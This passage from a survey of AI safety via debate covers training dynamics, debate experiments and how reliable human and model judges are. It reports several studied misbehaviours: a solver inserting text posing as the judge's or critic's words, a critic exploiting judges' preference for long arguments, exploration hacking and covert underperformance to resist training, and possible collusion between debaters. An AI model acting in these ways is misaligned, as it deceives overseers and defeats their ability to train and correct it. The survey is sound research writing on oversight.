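The theorems about debate show what good strategies can achieve, but not how a language model would learn to use them. In practice, a developer runs many debates between copies of a model, and after each batch a training algorithm makes the winning arguments slightly more likely. Each adjustment depends only on the latest batch, so training can miss an honest equilibrium even if one exists. Experiments from 2026 suggest that training against an opponent can make a model's answers more accurate, but the opponent in those experiments did not become honest.

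### Why training can miss an equilibrium

Matching pennies, the coin game described earlier, shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two players show heads, and write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so that x and y are zero for a fair coin. The first player wins xy on average and the second wins −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose each player keeps taking a small step of size η in the direction that raises its own winnings:

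x ← x + ηy, and y ← y − ηx.

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players spiral away from the equilibrium even though each always moves in the direction that would increase its own payoff.

Something similar could happen in debate. Alice might discover a misleading style of argument, and Bob might learn to rebut it. Alice would then move on to another style, and once Bob was out of practice at rebutting the first one, it would work again.

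Game theorists have a partial remedy called no-regret learning. A player's regret is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, in every round. A learning rule is "no-regret" if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret of at most ε, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, where neither could gain more than 2ε by switching. In matching pennies, players who adjust their strategies in small enough steps show heads about half the time over the whole run, even if their strategies never converge.

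Standard no-regret methods keep a score for every possible action, which is impractical when the actions are all the arguments a debater could make. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) avoids this by assuming an optimisation oracle, a procedure that returns the best response to any set of opposing strategies. The work per round then grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. For debaters, the oracle would be a training run that reliably finds the best argument against a given mix of opponents. Whether training can do that is much of what we want to know.

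The guarantee covers the average of all the strategies a player has used, while a developer normally deploys the last one. To use the average, the developer would have to keep earlier versions of the model and pick one at random for each question. Finally, reaching an equilibrium helps only if the equilibrium is truthful. Lechner and colleagues point out that the no-regret work on debate assumes that it is.

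### How much rests on finding the honest equilibrium

Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, argued about this in 2020 in the comments on Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. Shah said that debate needs only a weak version of it. There has to be a way to break down the question that a person could check piece by piece, but the debaters have to find it, not the person. Shah described requiring this of the debaters as equivalent to assuming that training finds the game's only equilibrium.

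Demski wanted an argument that would work even if people were easy to mislead. It assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", a reply that shows the judge what is wrong with it. In Demski's version of the game, a player gains 1 point for a reply that convinces the judge, and the player whose statement it defeats loses 2. If the penalty were only 1 point, a losing player might as well reply with a lie, because at worst they would lose the point they had gained, and the debate might end before the opponent could refute the lie. With a penalty of 2, a convincing lie is worth telling only if the opponent has less than an even chance of refuting it.

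The penalty can also discourage honest players from objecting. If a liar has more than an even chance of finding a convincing answer to an honest objection, the honest player does better to say nothing. Shah pointed out that the first player could then lie and the second would concede. In standard zero-sum debate, the second player would at least keep arguing.

Shah also argued that if every statement has a convincing reply, whether or not it is honest, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. The players could always reply, and the rules would not distinguish honest replies from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this and thought it safest to assume that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything. Honesty might still have an advantage because good replies to true claims are harder to find than good replies to false ones.

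This changes the argument for debate from one about equilibria to one about training. Perhaps debaters learn honest strategies first because they are easier, and then stay honest because their first clumsy lies lose. Demski suggested that a debater would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step" to leave the honest strategy. But Demski found it hard to be confident in the assumptions behind this account, and ended up trusting debate somewhat less. Even if the account is right, honesty could be temporary, because a longer training run or a more capable model might find the lies that earlier debaters missed.

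An honest equilibrium can also leave the debaters with little practice. In Demski's game, the second player concedes as soon as the first gives an honest answer, so most debates end almost immediately. The debaters then rarely train on the later rounds, where they would have to expose a determined liar.

### Learning what the judge accepts

In most of the theory, the debaters know from the start how the judge will react to any argument. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption and treat debate as online learning, where questions arrive one at a time. The debaters know which judges they might face, but not which one they have. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, answers yes or no. The Proposer then exchanges arguments with the other debater, the Responder, and the judge announces which answer the debate supports. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues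 measure success by how often the Proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the verdict.

Lechner and colleagues first show that training can fail if each debater minimises the number of debates it could lose in the worst case. The Responder's worst case is a Proposer who is always right and argues perfectly, because the Responder then loses every debate whatever it does. A Responder that always gives in therefore counts as optimal. In their example, the Proposer then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong answer that nobody challenges and repeating it forever. Judging the Responder by its regret, which leaves out the debates that no Responder could have won, fixes this. A Responder that minimises regret has to challenge wrong answers, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5 however long the run lasts.

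A second example is meant to show that debaters who compete can fail where debaters who cooperate succeed. The right answer to every question but one is "no", and the debaters know this. To defend "no" against every reply, the Proposer has to open with the right one of two arguments, and the right one varies unpredictably from question to question. If every question is new, a Proposer who always says "no" still loses half its debates on average against a good Responder, and no Proposer can guarantee a better result. Lechner and colleagues prove that opponents who aim for the best guaranteed result can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

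This result is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it may seem. In the example, a good Responder defeats a Proposer who always says "yes", so rewards for winning would still favour "no". But the best guarantee is so weak that a Proposer can meet it while giving many wrong answers. The cooperative debaters are a learning algorithm with the aim of answering correctly built in. Developers cannot simply reward a model for answering correctly, because nobody in the setup sees the correct answers. Nor can they assume that a model already has this aim, because debate is intended for models whose aims are in doubt.

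For cooperative debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case if the judge never errs. Its value depends on the set of possible judges and the length of the debates. They then allow the judge to give a false verdict in k rounds. For some sets of judges, every learner can be forced to make on the order of dk mistakes. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, which matches this lower bound up to a constant factor.

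In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each round, except in k rounds where the answer it sees is false. The counterpart of d is the Littlestone dimension L, and good methods make at most about

k + √(kL) + L

mistakes, leaving out constant factors on the last two terms. Suppose that d and L are both 10, and that 1,000 of 100,000 rounds go wrong. The ordinary learner makes roughly 1,100 mistakes, an error rate close to the 1% of bad feedback. The debaters could make on the order of 10,000, or 10%. More data doesn't close this gap if the judge keeps erring at the same rate.

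### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into subclaims and the other gives a probability for each. They used questions from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. At the end, an oracle took a majority vote over several checks to judge whether the last remaining subclaim was true. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle.

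Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. In each of up to 100 training iterations, Guan and Hou ran three debates per claim and updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score,

(y − p)²,

where p is the estimator's probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the oracle calls the subclaim true and 0 if not.

They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, using an algorithm called GRPO. It samples several responses to the same prompt, then makes those that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward encouraged the prover to find subclaims where the estimator was wrong and to reach correct final answers. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the starting model.

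The players learned very little. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 0.6 without a clear upward trend, and its Brier score remained noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities had moved from those of the starting model, stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50% even though it was given the passage.

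Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives do not lead to equilibria that gradient training can learn. They call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale". They report in the abstract that the agents converged on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

Guan and Hou's measurements do not support such a strong reading. Their schedule allows at most 20 updates to the prover in 100 iterations, and the flat KL divergence means that those updates barely changed it. They say themselves that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. A prover that has barely changed has not converged on a strategy, so its behavior cannot show which strategy the game's incentives favor.

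The estimator's reward was also different from the one in the protocol. If a subclaim has a probability π of being true, the expected Brier score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p²,

which is lowest when p = π. The estimator therefore had a direct incentive to report accurate probabilities, and the oracle supplied the answers. In the protocol, the estimator has no such answers to learn from. Its reward is the negative of the prover's, and any accuracy has to come from competition between the two. Guan and Hou replaced this part of the game with supervised learning, so their experiment could not test whether the competition works.

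The experiment does show that small models struggle with the basic skills the protocol needs. The estimator did not become reliable even with the correct answers to learn from, and the prover could not break down a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou list the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of any test for obfuscated arguments among the experiment's limitations. For future work, they suggest making sure the oracle is consistent and training the estimator on its own before letting the two players adapt to each other. To test the incentives themselves, one would want to train a prover until its reward clearly rises, then check whether its answers also become more accurate.

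### Training runs in which debate helped

Simpler forms of debate have produced clearer results. Early experiments often used QuALITY because it offers an easy way to give debaters an advantage over the judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it, but the judge has not read it. There are two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model on such debates against copies of itself and found that judges became more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters had produced no significant improvement. However, the 2024 debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether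 a model that chooses its own answers would learn to choose true ones.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the reward comes from a model's verdicts. In reward hacking, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In their game, Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a judge decides whether her final answer is correct. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It gave eight independent verdicts each time. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

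The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge read her solution without any criticism from Bob. In the other, her reward came from a check against the correct answer, and this served as an approximate upper limit. The debaters and the judge never saw the correct answers during debate training, but the researchers used them to measure progress.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened as training continued |
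|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while Alice's reward kept rising |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the upper limit. More importantly, it kept accuracy at its peak later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in her solutions that posed as the judge's or Bob's words. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and the judge's reviews became shorter and more superficial. With Bob, she did not develop this habit, although she sometimes took shortcuts or declared a problem flawed. Staying at the peak is especially useful where nobody knows the correct answers, because developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

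Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycling that can occur in matching pennies. They had each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Later versions of each player did better at first, but after about 40% of training the results were fairly stable and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

Some of the delay in reward hacking under debate could come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate only a quarter as high as for the judge alone, and about half of each batch trained Bob instead of Alice. The three runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much slower learning would delay reward hacking. Slower learning is a less likely explanation for the higher peak, but that result comes from only three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, and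 Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty.

Training made Alice more accurate, but it did not make Bob honest. His default instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important errors. He often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problems. He behaved the same way when instructed to make the strongest case against Alice.

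This is because the rules always set Bob's reward at 1 minus Alice's, so he could win only by persuading the judge that her answer was wrong. In the original proposal, both debaters could give the same true answer and compete over how well they supported it. Bob could not do this in Kenton and colleagues' game, and when Alice was right, his reward favoured misleading the judge. The game can still improve Alice's answers, because a correct solution is harder to attack than a false one.

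With no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost all problems, apparently because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting him to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. They also mention concurrent work on easier mathematics problems, where the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge.

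In another test, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and rewarded Bob based on the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he made only slow progress when he had to persuade the judge of the right verdict. Knowing the truth and learning to convince a particular judge of it seem to be separate skills. Lechner and colleagues study the same problem in theory.

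It is less clear that the opponent needs training at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 difficult programming, proof and puzzle questions, it had a model write 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. It simulated stronger players by selecting the solutions and criticisms that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting solutions on the judge's opinion alone sometimes made them less accurate. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the strongest criticisms barely improved it further.

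Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. The two results may be compatible, because selecting among 50 solutions to one question can exploit only tricks those solutions already contain. In a long training run, Alice can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others, including tricks that work on a critic who never adapts. Training the critic too may be worthwhile only once Alice starts reusing tricks this way.

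### Debaters that want something besides winning

So far, the debaters have wanted nothing except to win. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, studied people with two motives, who want to find the truth but dislike changing their minds. In the basic version of their model, two debaters each have an opinion on three propositions. They take turns making arguments that rule out certain combinations of opinions. A debater whose combination is no longer possible moves to one that requires the fewest changes. Each debater's payoff is

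w · v − c,

where v is the number of true beliefs at the end, c is the number of changes of opinion along the way, and w is the value placed on a true belief.

If w is low, at least one debater refuses to take part in equilibrium, and neither learns anything. If w is high, there is an equilibrium in which both debaters challenge their own beliefs by arguing from premises they accept to conclusions they reject. At intermediate values, caring more about truth sometimes leaves the pair with less accurate beliefs. This happens when the equilibrium requires the debaters to choose at random between strategies. Each debater has to keep the other indifferent between the options, so the more one wants the truth, the more often the other has to use arguments that hinder finding it. The model has no judge, and an AI debater may not mind changing its position, but the model does show that strengthening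 one good motive can fail to help when another motive conflicts with it.

An AI model might also use its behaviour during training to protect an aim of its own. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. In a simple model of training, the expected push towards an argument is proportional to

(probability of using the argument) × (its advantage).

Even an argument with a large advantage gets almost no reinforcement if the model is very unlikely to make it. If a model makes an honest concession in one debate in a million, a run of 100,000 debates has about a 90% chance of including none. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids a behaviour so that training will not reinforce it.

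In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. These models resisted training in the chosen areas while still doing well on related tasks. The researchers also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back their exploration if they know enough about how they are being trained. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

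In debate, if Alice avoids mentioning a flaw in her answer, Bob can win by pointing it out. Exploration hacking is therefore most dangerous when both debaters hold back, which amounts to collusion. The debaters are often copies of one model, so they could both adopt a policy of silence without communicating.

The zero-sum reward gives the debaters no reason to collude, but other rewards can. Vojtech Kovarik, quoted by Demski, imagines a debater that could point out a hard-to-explain flaw. Doing so would raise its chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but it does better to keep quiet if confusion means that both players lose.

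Demski thought that worries about collusion treat the training process too much like a person. If the players in a prisoner's dilemma learn only from the immediate result of each move, they learn to defect, because defecting earns a higher reward regardless of any agreement between them. Similarly, if one debate in a thousand includes a betrayal that wins, a run of 100,000 debates contains about a hundred examples for training to reinforce. Demski allowed that a model might develop aims of its own during training and collude to serve them. Such a model would have to avoid betrayals almost completely, or training would gradually undo the collusion.

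Kenton and colleagues tested whether rewards can overcome bad intentions by instructing Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs, also telling Bob to mislead the judge. Training overrode the instruction to Alice, whose accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in ordinary debate. But with a weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors. This was a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than an aim that a model has acquired through training. Kenton and colleagues left that harder case for later work.

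Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) came closer to it, using small models they had trained to give poor answers. Weaker judges and longer debates both slowed the return to good performance. Recovery was especially slow on topics where the debaters also had instructions to underperform. Further tests suggested that this was because improvements on other topics no longer carried over. The researchers had first suspected collusion, but the debaters agreed with each other less often on the topics where they had these instructions than on others. The bad behaviour could last without the debaters cooperating or skilfully sabotaging their training.

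## Judges who make mistakes

A debater trained to win learns to do whatever the judge rewards. Even with capable players and training that goes well, debate fails if a debater can talk the judge into a wrong answer. The theorems mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the judge answers small questions correctly. Since 2023, researchers have tested debate with human and language-model judges. Debate has helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked and could prove what they said. Results have been mixed when the judge could already see everything relevant.

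### What the theory assumes about the judge

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the usual model of the judge, which comes from the work on doubly-efficient debate. Each small question z has a random answer O(z), which is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Asking the same question again produces a fresh answer, independent of the first but with the same probabilities. The debate is about a long procedure M that consults this oracle along the way. The correct answer to the main question x is "yes" if

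Pr[M(x) = 1] > 2/3

and "no" if this probability is below 1/3.

A real judge fits this description only under strong conditions. The chance of each answer has to depend only on the question, not on who is arguing or how well. Mistakes have to be independent, so that asking more people gives a better estimate. The answer people usually give also has to be right, because the model contains no other standard of truth.

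If each person has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of people share a misconception, a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes the error more certain. The theory treats this misconception as part of the definition of the right answer rather than as an error, so a successful debate reproduces it.

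Real judges also read the arguments before they decide. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Even trained judges are prone to anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first figure they hear), hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning. If a debater's wording can make a wrong verdict more likely, the judge no longer behaves like an oracle, and training will reward the debater for finding that wording. The damage can be out of proportion to the number of bad verdicts, as the lower bound on mistakes under misjudged rounds showed.

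### Judges who have not read the story

To test a judge, researchers need questions with known answers and debaters who have some advantage over the judge. In some experiments the judge lacks information, usually because the researchers hide a document. In others the judge sees everything but is less able than the debaters to work out the answer, and in a few the judge has neither disadvantage. The difference matters because a debater who quotes from a hidden document can help the judge even if the argument around the quotation is poor.

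In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, to argue about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judge could see only short, verified quotations from the stories. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

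Judges decided when to stop, and their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. This rewards judges for reporting their real degree of confidence, and for stopping once another round is unlikely to teach them much.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. In consultancies, dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the decisive passage. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, debate lost its advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

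*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same dataset. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model call picked the most persuasive one. The researchers also measured how well judges did with no help and with the full text of the story.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Whole story |
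|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. When people judged a debate wrongly, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

People judged almost as well from a debate as from the story itself, but model judges did much better with the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found that even weak model judges did best when they read the article themselves, on three tasks where the article was normally hidden. Debate is therefore most useful where the evidence is too long for the judge to read. Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which suggests they were good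 at finding the passages that mattered.

These results also depend on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues warn that without one, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Judges who can see everything

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also tested judges who had all the information but less ability. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge before four judges of different strengths. The study used 128 questions for each of nine tasks, including the tasks with hidden articles, and generated about five million model responses.

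Debate again beat a single adviser, but when the judges could see the whole question, it did little better than letting them answer alone. GPT-3.5 improved significantly with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, where it lacked neither information nor ability.

This makes the single adviser look like an easy baseline to beat. An adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a worst case, and a judge may do better by ignoring the adviser. The case is still relevant because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, once an AI system is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

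Kenton and colleagues also looked at sessions in which the adviser's assigned answer matched the model's own choice. On questions without a hidden article, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would be 84% accurate but would never catch a mistake. Judges did tend to agree with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent was present, they were much better at spotting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This is probably a good trade-off if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because a model that is rewarded for its mistakes will repeat them.

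*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without forcing any model to lie. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which calculates one score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones, each combining precision and recall, and averages the two. If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves them all is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

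| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from single adviser to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

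A simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected only slightly more correct ones.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it reached with a single adviser, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with a critic in the transcript. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so we cannot tell which matters more.

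One independent criticism gave the judge almost all of the benefit, and later rounds added nothing. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. These tasks may be too short to need the extra rounds that the theory relies on, or the models may not yet be able to use them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Real judges often have prior opinions about the questions they decide, unlike judges in the QuALITY experiments, who were asked about the plots of obscure science fiction stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which a single adviser replaces the two debaters, both groups were more accurate after debates, and the benefit was larger among people with mainstream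 views. When these people were wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy raised their confidence significantly more than debate did (20.0% against 9.9%).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people and eight language models. The researchers wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

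People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker. The debate group started ten points lower by chance, which left it more room to improve, and finished only nine points higher, a difference that could easily be luck with roughly a hundred people in each group. A final accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two answers is also far from reliable.

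The models' results varied widely when the researchers simply asked them the questions before and after a debate.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma answered most questions correctly by itself, but did no better than guessing after reading the debate.

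Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best by supplying facts the judge does not have. The model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so debate could teach them little and might make their judgments worse. The human judges lacked information, even though nobody had hidden a document from them. On this reading, the study fits the earlier pattern from QuALITY.

The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, so the debate reinforced the false belief. They had prompted the model to stay in character but also to change its mind if it heard good reasons, so the result may show how the model balances two instructions more than how it revises a belief.

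Groups of judges could help if their mistakes are independent. Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed diverse juries as a defence against debaters who exploit a judge's systematic errors, and Carro and colleagues tested the idea. When they combined people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate made no difference.

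Voting gave panels of models no significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In three-member panels of identical models, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. Copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, so adding more copies to a panel helps little. Discussion can make the panel less accurate by pulling the minority towards the majority even when the majority is wrong.

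### Style, length and confidence

Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen debates that their judges got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per debate. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had played to a mistaken intuition. Superficial behaviour by the debaters was a cause in 13%, and rhetoric in 8%. Judges were therefore misled less often by rhetoric than by missing a clear argument, but these debaters had never trained against a particular judge. The trained critic in the previous section soon learned its judge's preference for longer arguments.

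Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments and particular positions in the transcript, so they capped each transcript at 900 words and ran every judgement twice, with the order reversed the second time. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranking the arguments in online debates did worse with long arguments than with short ones, though worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem. However, in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 Google DeepMind study, step-by-step reasoning either made the judges worse or made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' better reasoning with their own.

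A word limit is a simple defence, but Kenton and colleagues note that the limits in their 2026 training runs can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. A judge most needs a critic's help with such errors.

It is hard to tell how much persuasion comes from style and how much from substance. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used legal cases and prompted the advocate models in two ways, meant to separate legal content from rhetorical form, but the differences were small and only one was statistically significant. Judge models were usually easier to persuade in American cases than in those from England and Wales, and hardest to persuade in Irish ones. The models presumably know American law best, so this suggests that legal substance accounted for some of the persuasion. But the variation between jurisdictions was significant for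 only 13 of the 40 judge set-ups.

Judges will sometimes be wrong, so it would help if they knew when. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, which used verified quotations, discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and human judges were right on 94% of those. The same threshold gave only 74% accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment with science questions, so a developer cannot carry over a threshold from one setting to the other. When Michael and colleagues' judges reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time.

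In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, Bowman (2023) said he would accept a method that left many questions undecided as long as the decisions it reached were right. His team had worked with its judges for several hours a week over several months, but the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

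Training makes debaters more persuasive, so we want to know whether that also makes judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision of their arguments. They rated each debater with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player with rating E₁ beats a player with rating E₂ with probability

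1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, where a single adviser addresses the judge, more persuasive advisers led judges to make more mistakes, since no opponent was there to challenge a better liar. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when skilled people replaced GPT-4, with accuracy rising in debate and falling in consultancy.

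The effect is weaker elsewhere. In the 2024 Google DeepMind study, every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, but on questions without a hidden article, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise the debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the underlying model affected persuasiveness more than any selection among arguments did, so the most persuasive debaters were usually the most capable ones. They may have helped the judge by finding better quotations.

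All of these models had also been through training that encourages honesty, so they may be unusually bad at defending falsehoods. Picking the best of 16 arguments is also mild pressure compared with a long training run. Bowman described early experiments at Anthropic in which training raised debaters' ratings by about 100 points, enough to win 64% of debates against the untrained version. The judge's accuracy improved too, but the judge was also a model, and the researchers had trained it on the correct answers.

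A debater should eventually exploit any gap between what is true and what persuades the judge, unless its opponent can close the gap with an equally persuasive reply. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Experiments with moderately skilled debaters cannot rule out such strategies.

### How far ahead the debaters can be

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They modelled oversight as a game between a guard, usually the weaker player, and a stronger system trying to get past it. In their model, each player's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Skill stays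 flat until the player is able enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability until it levels off.

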